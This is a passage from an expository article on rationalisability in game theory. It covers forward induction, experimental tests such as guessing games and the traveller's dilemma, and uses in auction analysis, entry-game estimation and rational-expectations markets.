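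Directed rationalisability gives priority to the restriction on beliefs. Catonini thinks this may be right if the restriction comes from a convention that everyone trusts, such as a general belief that officials are incorruptible. Catonini's alternative, selective rationalisability, gives priority to rationality. It first finds the strongly rationalisable strategies and then uses the restriction on beliefs to narrow them down, as far as the two are compatible. It suits an agreement that nobody can enforce, or a case where Bob has merely announced that he would report a bribe. If Ann offers one anyway, Bob has more reason to think she did not believe him than to think she is irrational.

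In some games, the two concepts give entirely different predictions under the same restriction. An analyst who knows only the payoffs cannot tell which concept to use, because Ann's and Bob's payoffs are the same whether her expectation comes from a convention or an announcement.

### Burning money

Forward induction also makes some predictions that look implausible. In an example by Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel, which Hammond examines, Rowena has no outside option but can publicly burn some of her money before the Battle of the Sexes. If she burns nothing, meeting at A gives (5, 1), meeting at B gives (1, 5), and both get nothing if they miss each other. Burning the money lowers all her payoffs by 2 and leaves Colin's unchanged. The elimination takes five rounds.

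| Round | Strategy eliminated | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rowena burns money and chooses B | She gets at most −1, but would get at least 0 without burning |
| 2 | Colin chooses b if she burns money | He must now expect A |
| 3 | Rowena does not burn money and chooses B | She gets at most 1, but could burn money, choose A and get 3 |
| 4 | Colin chooses b if she does not burn money | He must now expect A |
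| 5 | Rowena burns money and chooses A | She gets 3, but would get 5 without burning |

Rowena gets her favourite outcome without burning anything, because she could have. This result requires the players to believe in each other's rationality whenever possible and also to have strong belief at higher levels. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that a procedure of Stalnaker's, which relies on only the first of these, does not select it.

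Hammond does not find the prediction so surprising and compares it to an example of Schelling's. The buyers of a house can improve their bargaining position by making a large bet with someone else that they will not pay more than a certain price. Hammond acknowledges that the bet changes the buyers' payoffs, while an unused chance to burn money changes only what people expect. This difference weakens the comparison. The seller only has to learn of the bet to see that the buyers will not go higher, whereas Colin must treat Rowena's doing nothing as a deliberate signal and follow several rounds of reasoning to interpret it.

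If unused options matter, it is also hard to know where a game begins. A Battle of the Sexes might be the last stage of a longer game in which Rowena has already turned down a payoff of 2. Rationalisability rules out nothing in the short game and gives a single outcome in the long one. Hammond accepts this and concludes that analysts should ask what the players gave up before the game started.

### Adding caution

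Prudent rationalisability, which Heifetz and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines forward induction with caution, so players never completely rule out any strategy that fits the moves they have seen. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, derives it from a cautious form of strong belief. For as long as the moves allow, a player considers each of her opponents' strategies in a particular set infinitely more likely than any outside it, but she isn't certain that they are using strategies from that set. De Vito proves that the surviving strategies are those left after repeatedly removing all weakly dominated strategies.

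Prudent and strong rationalisability make the same prediction in the money-burning game, so adding caution does not remove that result. Their predictions differ in a game of Roger Myerson's that Hammond analyses. Player 1 can stop, which gives her a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 0. If she continues, player 2 can stop, which gives her 2 and him 7. If he also continues, they choose simultaneously from the table below.

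| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 1, 8 |

R is always better than L for player 2, so player 1 would choose D if she believes he is rational. Player 2 would then get 8 by continuing and 7 by stopping, so he would continue. Player 1 would get only 1, so she stops immediately. Strong rationalisability follows this reasoning.

But a cautious player 1 would never continue intending to choose D. That plan gives her 2 if player 2 stops and 1 if he does not, whereas not continuing gives her 2 for certain. Under prudent rationalisability, player 2 would therefore infer that a player 1 who continues intends to choose U, even though U makes sense only if she hopes that he will mistakenly choose L. He would then stop and take 7, because continuing would give him only 1.

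Player 1 stops immediately under both concepts, so they differ only about what player 2 would do if player 1 did not stop. As De Vito explains, prudent rationalisability gives priority to caution. After a surprise, players still believe that the others are cautious, even if this means attributing to them a strategy that is not strongly rationalisable. Hammond prefers the prediction that player 2 would continue, because it does not require player 2 to think that player 1 is counting on him to make a mistake.

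### When players are unsure of the payoffs

Two recent results on whether forward induction survives small doubts about payoffs differ but are compatible, because they concern different kinds of doubt. Wang finds that strong rationalisability is a robust refinement of weak rationalisability. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, find that the predictions of strong rationalisability are fragile.

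A small change to the outside-option game shows the difference. Suppose meeting at A is worth either 1.99 or 2.01 to Rowena, and only she knows which. Colin is initially certain that it is 1.99, so he expects her to stay out, but she goes in. If everyone agrees that both values are possible, he can explain her move by concluding that the value is 2.01 and that she is choosing A. He then chooses a, so forward induction still works even though his initial belief was wrong.

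In Wang's framework, players can have any initial beliefs about the payoffs and about each other's beliefs, but it is common knowledge which payoffs are possible. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin also find that strong rationalisability is robust to small errors in initial beliefs.

The negative result concerns players who disagree about what is possible. Suppose Colin thinks that 1.99 is the only possible value and that everyone knows this. Rowena knows what he thinks, but the true value is 2.01. If she goes in, Colin cannot explain her choice as rational, because he believes she gave up 2 for at most 1.99. He may then expect B and choose b. Rowena can still reasonably go in hoping for a, so they may fail to coordinate.

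This mismatch remains possible however close the two values are to 2. But if everyone knows that the value is exactly 2, strong rationalisability excludes the mismatch. Rowena could then rationally go in if she were certain of a, so Colin would have to expect A. An arbitrarily small disagreement can therefore allow an outcome that strong rationalisability otherwise rules out. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin trace the problem to cases like this, in which one player has good reason to make a move that the other cannot see as rational.

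They also show that backward rationalisability, which extends backward induction to games with uncertain payoffs, does not have this weakness. Under this concept, a player can treat a surprising move as a mistake and expect everyone to play rationally from then on. In all versions of the outside-option game, Colin can therefore suppose that Rowena went in by mistake and will now choose B because she expects b. The prediction is more robust in this game but rules out less.

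Strong rationalisability can lose its advantage even when the players agree about which payoffs are possible. Suppose everyone in the original outside-option game thinks Rowena might like B so much that she would go there whatever Colin did. Colin may start out certain that she doesn't, but he can change his mind if she goes in, and then choose b, so staying out is again reasonable for Rowena. Wang shows that this happens generally under the richness condition. Every move then makes sense under some possible payoffs, so strong rationalisability allows everything that weak rationalisability does.

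An analyst who relies on forward induction therefore needs to know which payoffs the players consider possible, including those to which they assign probability zero. Colin can infer A from Rowena's entry only if he rules out, even after a surprise, that she prefers B to staying out.

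## How does each concept fare against what people do?

In a laboratory, experimenters can read the payoffs aloud to everyone and then see what people choose. To judge the results, they need a way to compare a concept that predicts one outcome with one that allows many. Counting correct predictions is not enough, because the more outcomes a theory allows, the more easily it is correct. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal therefore argued that a theory that predicts a set of outcomes should be judged on its precision as well as its errors.

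### Scoring a permissive theory

Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, analysed a simple way to do this. The score is

m = r − a,

where r is the share of observations that the theory predicts correctly and a is the share of possible outcomes that it allows.

Suppose a game has nine possible outcomes. One theory allows a single outcome, which occurs 30% of the time, so it scores 0.30 − 1/9, or about 0.19. A second theory allows that outcome and three others, which together occur 80% of the time, so it scores 0.80 − 4/9, or about 0.36. The second theory scores higher because its three extra outcomes make up a third of the possibilities but half of the observations. A theory that allows all nine outcomes scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is also the average score of a theory whose outcomes are chosen at random.

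The measure suits rationalisability, which divides strategies into those it allows and those it excludes. It works less well for theories that predict how often people choose each action, because it treats a near miss as a complete failure. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) therefore uses two measures based on the size of a theory's errors. Both compare the theory with a naive rule, such as predicting that people choose every action equally often.

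Completeness is the theory's reduction in prediction error on real data, compared with the naive rule, as a share of the largest reduction that any theory could achieve. Restrictiveness measures how badly the theory fits many randomly generated patterns of behaviour. The analyst fits the theory to each pattern as closely as possible and averages the ratio of its error to the naive rule's error. A theory that can fit any pattern has a restrictiveness of 0.

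For example, one version of prospect theory, a leading psychological account of choice under risk, is 95% complete for a set of lotteries but has a restrictiveness of only 0.29. It would also have fitted most random data fairly well, which makes its close fit to the real data less impressive.

Both measures let the analyst choose the theory's parameters after seeing the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead draws them from values that earlier researchers considered plausible. On similar lottery data, with parameters drawn this way, prospect theory keeps 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility keeps 85%. This issue arises for some of rationalisability's rivals, but not for rationalisability itself, which has no parameters to choose.

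### Guessing a fraction of the average

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) studied games in which 15 to 18 people each named a number from 0 to 100. Only the person closest to a fixed fraction of the average won a prize, which was 20 German marks (about $13). If the fraction is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. Any higher common guess would give each player a reason to go lower.

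| | Half the average | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 48 | 67 |
| Equilibrium guess | 0 | 0 |
| Average guess in the first round | 27 | 37 |
| Best guess, given what others did | About 13.5 | About 25 |

Nobody named 0 in the first round of these games, and only 6% of players named a number below 10. Equilibrium would also have been poor advice, since 0 would have been too low to win.

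Many textbooks use this game to illustrate repeated elimination, but ordinary rationalisability rules out almost no guesses. If a player expects everyone else to name 80, naming 79 is a best response, because the target is well below both numbers and she wins the whole prize. Naming 80 is a best response if she expects everyone else to name a slightly higher number, and so on. Since players may name fractions, this chain of beliefs can continue forever without reaching 100, so every number below 100 is rationalisable. As Nagel notes, reaching 0 requires repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies. The first-round guesses therefore contradict equilibrium but not rationalisability. Yet both concepts score close to zero on Selten's measure, because equilibrium allows almost no guesses and is wrong, while rationalisability allows almost all of them.

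Nagel described the guesses better by counting steps of reasoning from 50, the average if people guess at random. When the target is half the average, one step gives 25 and two give 12.5. Almost half the first-round guesses were close to one or two steps, and at most 10% were at three or more. Many people therefore came close to the best guess without reasoning very far.

### How many levels of belief do people have?

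Someone might guess 12.5 because she likes low numbers, not because she reasoned through two steps. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, designed "ring games" to separate the levels of belief more cleanly. Four players each choose one of three actions. For players 1, 2 and 3, the payoff depends on the player's own action and the next player's. Player 4's payoff depends on his own action and player 1's, but one of his actions is dominant, meaning that it gives him the highest payoff whatever player 1 does.

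The game has two versions, which differ only in which of player 4's actions is dominant. A rational player 4 changes his action from one version to the other. Player 3 has the same payoffs in both, so he has a reason to change only if he believes that player 4 is rational. Player 2 has a reason to change only if he also believes that player 3 believes this, and player 1 needs one more level of belief. Elimination solves both versions in four rounds, so rationalisability and equilibrium make the same predictions.

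Each of the 116 participants played all four roles in both versions, without learning what anyone else had done. Kneeland matched each person's eight choices to the closest pattern.

| What the person's choices indicate | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Rationality | 93% |
| Rationality and belief that others are rational | 71% |
| One further level of belief | 44% |
| At least two further levels | 22% |

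In the supplementary data to Kneeland's paper, only 21 people, or 18%, made the equilibrium choice all eight times. The results support the first round of elimination and, to a lesser extent, the second, but few people can be relied on to complete the fourth. In the Cournot duopoly described earlier, four rounds still leave outputs from 37.5 to 45, so reasoning alone is unlikely to bring most people close to the equilibrium output of 40.

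These percentages depend on the assumption that people who do not reason about player 4 choose the same action in both versions. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, cite an experiment by Lim and Xiong in which more than three-quarters of participants changed their actions between two identical ring games. Some of the changes that Kneeland counts as reasoning may therefore be noise.

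People's choices also depend on how attractive particular actions are. When 200 students in San Diego played Kneeland's games, the results were similar to the original ones. The students also played versions in which players 1, 2 and 3 each had a tempting action that elimination removes. This action had the highest average payoff and never gave a payoff of zero. In these versions, the share of students at the highest level by Kneeland's method fell from 18.5% to zero, and 80% chose the tempting action as player 1.

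Someone who stops after two rounds may be unable to go further, or may doubt that the others will. To separate these explanations, Chen, Fong and Lin told participants that they were playing against fully rational computers. They used ring games and a two-player guessing game in which payoffs fall steadily with distance from the target, so that ordinary elimination leads to a single number. People chose equilibrium strategies more often against the computers than against the recorded choices of other people, so at least some of the failure to play equilibrium in earlier experiments came from doubts about opponents. A rational player can have such doubts, but they conflict with the common belief in rationality that rationalisability assumes.

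It is less clear whether each person has a stable depth of reasoning. About 38% of participants showed the same level in both kinds of game against the computers. Chen, Fong and Lin regard this as evidence of a lasting trait, but the share is only six percentage points higher than they would expect if the levels in the two games were unrelated. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game may strongly affect the level researchers find. Their participants' levels in ring games and guessing games correlated at only 0.10.

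### The traveller's dilemma

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, show how a sharp prediction can succeed in one game and fail in another that differs by a single number. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, but the person who made it gets a bonus of R and the other pays a penalty of R. If the claims are equal, each receives that amount.

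Suppose R is 5. If the other player claims 300, claiming 299 earns 304, while matching the claim earns only 300. Claiming 300 is not optimal under any belief, because some lower claim always has a higher expected payoff. The same argument then eliminates 299, 298, and so on. After 120 rounds only 180 remains, so it is the only rationalisable claim and the only equilibrium. The argument is the same if R is 180.

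Fifty people played the game with each penalty. When R was 180, nearly 80% claimed 180. When R was 5, roughly the same share claimed 300, and the average claim was 280. On Selten's measure, the prediction of 180 scores almost 0.8 with the large penalty and at most about 0.2 with the small one.

The prediction's success with the large penalty does not show that people reasoned through 120 rounds. A claim of 180 guarantees at least 180 cents, while any higher claim could leave a player with nothing, so a cautious player would choose 180 without that reasoning. So would a player who thought the other player equally likely to make any claim. With the small penalty, that same player would claim 290 or 291.

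The first round of elimination already rules out claims of 300, so we cannot explain them by saying that people stopped reasoning early. Risk aversion does not explain them either, because whatever claims a player thinks possible, some lower claim never does worse than 300 against them and sometimes does better. However, claiming 300 instead of 299 costs at most 5 cents, and a player who cares a little about the other person's earnings might not consider it a mistake at all. Elimination treats a loss of 5 cents the same as a loss of 180.

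In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed the two players' bonuses and penalties separately. The change in a player's own bonus and penalty accounted for the whole effect that changing both players' had on claims. This fits the idea that most people weigh their own gains and losses against a rough guess about the other player. Some also seem to consider the other player's incentives, since people with a low penalty claimed less when the other player's was high.

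### When rationalisability allows everything

Equilibrium can also fail in games where rationalisability allows every choice and so cannot be wrong. Goeree and Holt tested a game in which the row player wants to match the column player, who wants to avoid a match. They varied only X, the row player's payoff when the players choose Top and Left.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
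| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, the row player must choose Top half the time whatever X is, because that makes the column player indifferent. Changing X should therefore change only how the column player plays. Twenty-five people played each role.

| X | Top in equilibrium | Top observed | Left in equilibrium | Left observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
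| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The column players came fairly close to equilibrium, but the row players mostly went for the larger payoff. Every strategy is rationalisable in all three versions, so rationalisability scores zero. It is consistent with these results, but it would have been equally consistent with the opposite ones.

These experiments count against equilibrium as a general account of how people play a game for the first time. They also support rationalisability less than its hit rate suggests. The data seldom contradict it when it allows many actions, but when it reaches a sharp prediction through many rounds of elimination, that prediction is wrong in the same way as equilibrium's. The best evidence for rationalisability comes from games that need only one or two rounds. In the 466 three-by-three games that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed,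 players chose the typical strictly dominated action only 3% of the time.

### Level-k models and M equilibrium

Nagel's account of first-round guesses became the basis of level-k models. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. A level-1 choice is a best response to some belief, so it survives the first round of elimination under rationalisability. A level-2 choice is a best response to a choice that survived, so it survives the second round, and in general a level-k choice survives k rounds. Level-k models make much sharper predictions because they specify a single belief for each level, whereas rationalisability allows any belief about the surviving strategies.

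In the matching game, a level-1 row player who expects Left and Right equally often chooses Top when X is 320, because Top pays 180 on average and Bottom pays 60. When X is 44, she chooses Bottom. A level-2 column player expects this and chooses Right when X is 320 and Left when X is 44. Most people made these choices.

The level-k model's extra precision depends on an assumption about level 0. Starting from 50 fits Nagel's guesses well, but some people may start elsewhere, and in a game with a tempting action they may start from that action. The same choice can therefore indicate a different level of reasoning depending on the starting point.

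Fudenberg and colleagues compared three models of this kind on 21,393 first-time choices in the 466 games. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players differ in level, and each responds to a mixture of the levels below her own. In the noisy level-1 model, everyone treats the opponent's actions as equally likely and chooses better actions more often. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(λu), where u is the action's average payoff and λ measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. The third model adds the same kind of noise to the cognitive hierarchy model.

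| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 44% | 0.92 |
| Noisy level-1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Noisy cognitive hierarchy | 73% | 0.82 |

Noisy level-1 does best overall, since it fits the data as well as the more complicated model and rules out more possible patterns of play. All three models fit real behaviour much better than they fit random patterns. On this evidence, most of what researchers can predict about first-time play comes from people responding to their own payoffs, with little reasoning about what the opponent will do. But the games are small, and an average hides differences between them. In earlier work, Fudenberg and Liang found that equilibrium predicted the most common choice better in some kinds of game.

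M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis introduced in 2021, loosens the link between beliefs and behaviour. Players need not always choose a best response, but they must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. Their beliefs may be wrong, provided those beliefs imply the same ranking of actions as correct beliefs would. Like rationalisability, the concept allows a set of outcomes, but it differs in letting players sometimes choose a dominated action and in excluding beliefs that would mislead them about which action is best.

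When X is 320 in the matching game, Top pays more than Bottom if the chance of Left is above 12.5%. M equilibrium then requires the row player to choose Top more than half the time. That makes Right better for the column player, so he must choose Left less than half the time. M equilibrium therefore allows any pair with Top above 50% and Left between 12.5% and 50%. That is about 19% of all possible pairs, and it includes the observed pair. When X is 44, it allows about 20% of the pairs, again including the observed one. M equilibrium thus scores about 0.8 on Selten's measure for these two versions, although two games are a very small test.

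M equilibrium fares worse in the traveller's dilemma with the small penalty. Because so many people claimed 300, a claim of 299 would have earned more on average. M equilibrium therefore requires more people to claim 299 than 300, which did not happen. The level-1 prediction of 290 or 291 is not exactly right either, but it is much closer than 180.

### What experience changes

People who play a game repeatedly often move towards equilibrium. Nagel's participants played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each. When the target was half the average, the typical guess fell from between 14 and 30 in the first round, depending on the group, to 2 or less in the last. When the target was two-thirds of the average, the typical guess was still between 3 and 10 in the last round. With a target of four-thirds of the average, everyone guessing 100 is an equilibrium, and the share of participants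 who guessed 100 rose to 68% by the fourth round.

In the games where guesses fell, they fell because people started from a lower number each round, not because they reasoned more deeply. The most common guess in later rounds was still about two steps below a starting point, but that point was now the previous round's average instead of 50, so each lower average led to lower guesses in the next round. This is much closer to Nash's "mass-action" account of equilibrium, in which people learn from results, than to common belief in rationality.

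Experience does not always have this effect. In a 1999 experiment, Monica Capra, Goeree and colleagues had people play a traveller's dilemma ten times. With large penalties, claims fell almost to the bottom of the range, but with the smallest penalty they stayed close to the top. When the penalty is that small, someone who claims the maximum loses only a few cents and so learns little from the mistake.

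Nagel contrasts several other experiments on repeated play. In a market with ten buyers and one seller, behaviour started far from equilibrium and then approached it. In the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or to pass a growing sum of money, behaviour remained quite different from equilibrium even after repetition, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma played a fixed number of times. These last two results also count against strong rationalisability, which predicts that the first player in the centipede game stops at once and that players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma never cooperate.

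## What do researchers use the benchmark for?

Rationalisability can show what a forecast depends on, though it is rarely the best forecast of what people will do. A conclusion that holds for every rationalisable strategy does not require players to have correct beliefs, but one that fails for some of these strategies depends partly on the equilibrium assumption. Researchers have made this comparison in studies of auctions, market data and the design of voting rules.

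### Separating a mistake from the equilibrium assumption

When several firms bid for a tract of land that may contain oil, the winner is usually the firm with the most optimistic estimate, so that estimate is probably too high. Bidders who overlook this often lose money when they win. Economists call this mistake the winner's curse, and it occurs reliably in laboratory experiments.

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's cursed equilibrium, a leading explanation from 2005, assumes that players correctly predict how often others will take each action but ignore what those actions reveal about the others' information. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) point out that these assumptions are hard to reconcile, because players with enough experience to know how others behave should also have noticed a mistake that lowers their own payoffs. Cohen and Li therefore drop the assumption of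 correct predictions but keep the mistake. Their procedure repeatedly removes every action that is not a "cursed response" to any belief about the opponents' surviving actions. A player who makes a cursed response has one belief about the unknown facts and another about what her opponents will do, and treats the two as independent.

In the main example, a market is good with probability ¾ and bad with probability ¼. Player 1 knows which it is. She gains 1 by entering a good market and loses 1 by entering a bad one, so she enters only if the market is good. Player 2 chooses whether to enter at the same time, without knowing which kind of market it is. He gets 0 if he stays out and the following payoffs if he enters.

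| | Good market | Bad market |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 enters** | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 1 stays out** | −1 | −5 |

If player 2 reasons correctly, he realises that player 1 will stay out only when the market is bad. Entering is then worth ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½, so he stays out.

A cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to enter with probability ¾, but he treats her decision as unrelated to the state of the market. He thinks that entering without her would give him ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−5) = −2 on average. He therefore values entering at ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = ¼, and he enters. Cursed rationalisability allows him only to enter, while ordinary rationalisability allows him only to stay out. An observer could therefore detect the mistake without assuming that anyone's predictions are correct, provided player 2 believes that player 1 will not choose a dominated action. A level-k model could also explain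 his entry, but only if he reasons one step and starts from the assumption that player 1 enters at least two-thirds of the time.

Cohen and Li prove that cursed rationalisability is the same as interim correlated rationalisability in an altered game, where each player's payoffs are averaged over the facts she does not know. Many standard results therefore carry over. With strategic complements, for example, the highest and lowest surviving actions form cursed equilibria.

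They apply the concept to the takeover game, in which a buyer makes a single offer for a company. The company is worth v to its owner, who knows v, and 1.5v to the buyer, who does not. The owner should accept any offer of at least v. Suppose v is equally likely to be anything from 1.50 to 6.00. A cursed buyer values the company at 1.5 times the average v, or about 5.63, whatever she offers. But if the owner accepts an offer of 3.56, v must be between 1.50 and 3.56, and the company is worth only about 3.80 to her on average.

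The same mistake can also make offers too low if v lies between 0.50 and 1.00, because a cursed buyer overlooks that a higher offer would win companies that are worth more. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman tested both cases in 1994, along with a third in which the mistake should make no difference.

| Range of v | Best offer | Cursed offer | Average offer observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
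| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

The offers erred in the direction that cursedness predicts, by slightly more than it predicts. Cohen and Li conclude that the experiment is evidence of the mistake even for someone who doubts that people predict each other correctly. They do not claim that it favours cursed rationalisability over cursed equilibrium, since both predict the same offers. It is also unclear how much the mistake has to do with other people, because the owner in the experiment was a computer that followed a known rule, and Gary Charness and Dan Levin later found similar overbidding when a card replaced the owner.

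Dropping the assumption that players' beliefs are correct lets the explanation cover people who are bidding for the first time. But it also permits too much. A buyer who is certain that the owner will refuse every offer can justify making any offer, so neither ordinary nor cursed rationalisability rules anything out. To get the predictions in the table, Cohen and Li require players to be cautious in the first round of elimination, as Dekel and Fudenberg did in 1990.

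Assuming that bidders are cautious does not always make the rational prediction precise enough to distinguish it from the cursed one. Cohen and Li also consider a second-price auction between two bidders for an object worth x + y, where one bidder knows x, the other knows y, and each number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 4. A cautious cursed bidder who knows x bids exactly x + 2.5. A cautious bidder who is not cursed could bid anything from x + 1 to x + 4, a range that includes the cursed bid. Cohen and Li therefore used the equilibrium bid of 2x as the rational prediction to test against. Inexperienced bidders in an earlier experiment bid about 1.13x + 2.64 on average, which is much closer to the cursed prediction than to the equilibrium bid.

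### What equilibrium adds to an estimate

Economists can often observe firms' choices but not their payoffs, so they infer the payoffs from the choices. This requires an assumption about how firms choose, usually that they play a Nash equilibrium. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, examined how much the inferences depend on that assumption.

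In their first example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns t if it enters alone and t − c if its rival enters too. The firms know these profits. The researcher sees only which firms entered each of many markets, and wants to estimate c, the cost of facing a competitor. Whatever its rival does, a firm should enter if t is above c and stay out if t is negative. If t is between 0 and c, its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

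Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer simulated such markets with c equal to 0.5 for both firms. If the researcher assumes a pure Nash equilibrium, the data confine the estimates to a small region around the true values. If she assumes only that each firm is rational, she can put a lower limit on c but no upper limit. In the simulation, both firms enter in about 10% of markets. In a pure equilibrium, this can happen only where both could make a profit despite the competition, which limits how large c can be. Without equilibrium, each firm may have entered because it wrongly expected to be alone, so even a very large c would fit the data.

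If the researcher also assumes that each firm believes the other is rational, the possible outcomes in each market are the same as under Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies. But equilibrium still restricts how often each outcome occurs. If t is 1 and c is 2 for both firms, each firm enters half the time in the mixed equilibrium, so they both enter the same market a quarter of the time. No combination of the game's equilibria makes this happen more often, whereas rationalisability allows both firms to enter every time.

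How much a researcher loses by dropping equilibrium again varies between games. If each firm knows only its own profit and there is one equilibrium, further rounds of elimination bring the predictions closer and closer to the equilibrium ones. The calculation is also easier, because the researcher never has to solve for an equilibrium. In first-price auctions, the predictions never converge to the equilibrium ones. In the two-bidder auction described earlier, a bid of 0.4 implies a value of 0.8 if the bidders are in equilibrium. Two rounds of elimination imply only that the value is at least 0.45, and more rounds add little. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer do not recommend abandoning equilibrium, and they doubt that doing so would be wise for first-price auctions. A permissive concept helps a researcher see what she can infer from the data without assuming equilibrium, but the range it leaves may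 be too wide to be useful.

Researchers might next use data to test which assumption is right. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) begins with an example in which the data cannot show this and a wrong guess leads to bad policy. A firm earns m − e if it enters a market alone and −e if its rival enters too. Its cost, e, follows the standard normal distribution and is negative when entering brings the firm other benefits.

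Suppose m is 0.84 and firms are wary, which is rationalisable: a firm whose profit depends on its rival stays out whenever the rival might reasonably enter. Both firms then enter 25% of markets, exactly one enters 62%, and neither enters the other 13%. An analyst might instead assume a pure equilibrium in which the more profitable firm enters whenever there is room for only one. She could match all three percentages exactly, but only by estimating m at about 0.36.

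Suppose the government offers firm 1 a subsidy for entering markets that firm 2 does not enter. The analyst expects fewer unserved markets, because under her assumption the subsidy can attract a firm only to markets that neither firm wanted. To see what wary firms would do, consider the markets that firm 1 would be willing to enter alone only with the subsidy.

| Firm 2's cost | Share of these markets | Who enters without the subsidy | Who enters with it |
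|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 50% | Firm 2 | Firm 2 |
| Between 0 and 0.84 | 30% | Firm 2 | Nobody |
| Above 0.84 | 20% | Nobody | Firm 1 |

In the middle row, firm 2 was sure of having the market to itself before the subsidy. With the subsidy, each firm fears that the other will enter, so both stay out. The subsidy therefore leaves more markets unserved.

Kashaev and Salcedo then give conditions under which a researcher can avoid this trap. Assuming only that behaviour is rationalisable, they prove that under these conditions the researcher can tell from the data whether it is also Nash equilibrium. For each firm, the researcher needs to observe something that affects only that firm's profit and varies widely, such as how far a market is from an airline's existing network. Firms must also behave the same way in any two markets with the same payoffs and general characteristics, however those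 payoffs arise. As the distance changes, firms move in and out of the range where their choice depends on the rival, and the researcher can work out how they behave there from changes in the frequencies of their choices. The proof also needs a technical assumption about the profits that the researcher cannot see, which the normal distribution satisfies.

The test generally fails without the condition that equal payoffs lead to equal behaviour, even if the researcher knows every payoff, as in a laboratory. That condition may not hold in practice, because the distance could also affect which firm seems the natural one to enter, just as Grand Central Station seems the natural meeting place to New Yorkers. Permissiveness helps in this test because the starting assumption has to allow for both wary firms and firms in equilibrium.

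### Can reasoning alone lead to the right price?

Farmers have to decide how much to plant before they know the price at which they will sell. Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, asked whether they could work out the price just by thinking about each other. ("Eductive" refers to this kind of reasoning, as opposed to learning from experience.)

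Suppose buyers want 12 − p units at a price of p, and farmers who expect a price of p grow 0.5p units in total. Each farm is too small to affect the price. In equilibrium, farmers expect a price of 8 and grow 4 units, and the price is 8. They can reach this forecast by reasoning. Nobody will pay more than 12, so farmers will grow at most 6 units and the price cannot fall below 6. If they all realise this, they will grow at least 3 units, so the price cannot rise above 9. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range until only 8 is left.

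Now suppose farmers respond more strongly to the expected price p, growing 2p units. The equilibrium price is 4, but farmers can no longer reach it by reasoning alone. If all farmers expected a price of 12, they would grow 24 units, more than buyers would take even for free, and the price would be 0. If all expected a price of 0, they would grow nothing and the price would be 12. They can't rule out any forecast between 0 and 12.

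| Round | Possible prices if supply is 0.5p | Possible prices if supply is 2p |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
| 1 | 6 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
| 2 | 6 to 9 | 0 to 12 |
| 3 | 7.5 to 9 | 0 to 12 |
| 4 | 7.5 to 8.25 | 0 to 12 |
| Limit | 8 | 0 to 12 |

If demand is A − Bp and supply is Cp, elimination leaves a single price when B is greater than C and every price from 0 to A/B when C is greater than B.

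The economist John Muth used a market of this kind in 1961 to introduce rational expectations, the hypothesis that people's forecasts match the predictions of the economist's own model. The hypothesis became central to macroeconomics. One attraction, as *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) explains, is that economists do not need to measure what people expect, because the theory implies it. Muth's supporters often defended the hypothesis as simply rationality applied to forecasting. Guesnerie objects that a correct forecast has to take account of other people's forecasts, which may be wrong. Correct forecasts follow from common knowledge of rationality and of the market when supply is 0.5p but not when it is 2p, so the defence works only in the first case.

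Permissiveness suits Guesnerie's purpose because a wide range of surviving prices shows that the farmers' reasoning alone won't bring their forecasts together. They might still learn the price from experience, although the simplest kind of learning fails in the same cases. If farmers always expect last year's price, the price gradually approaches 8 when supply is 0.5p. When supply is 2p, any departure from 4 leads to wider and wider swings.

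The test can also show what would make forecasting easier. Guesnerie finds that it helps if producers decide in sequence and can see earlier decisions. Suppose the farmers with a supply of 2p plant in three equal groups, and each group sees how much the earlier ones have planted. The last group's supply is only ⅔p, which is less responsive than demand, so its members can work out the price. The earlier groups can anticipate this, and everyone arrives at 4.

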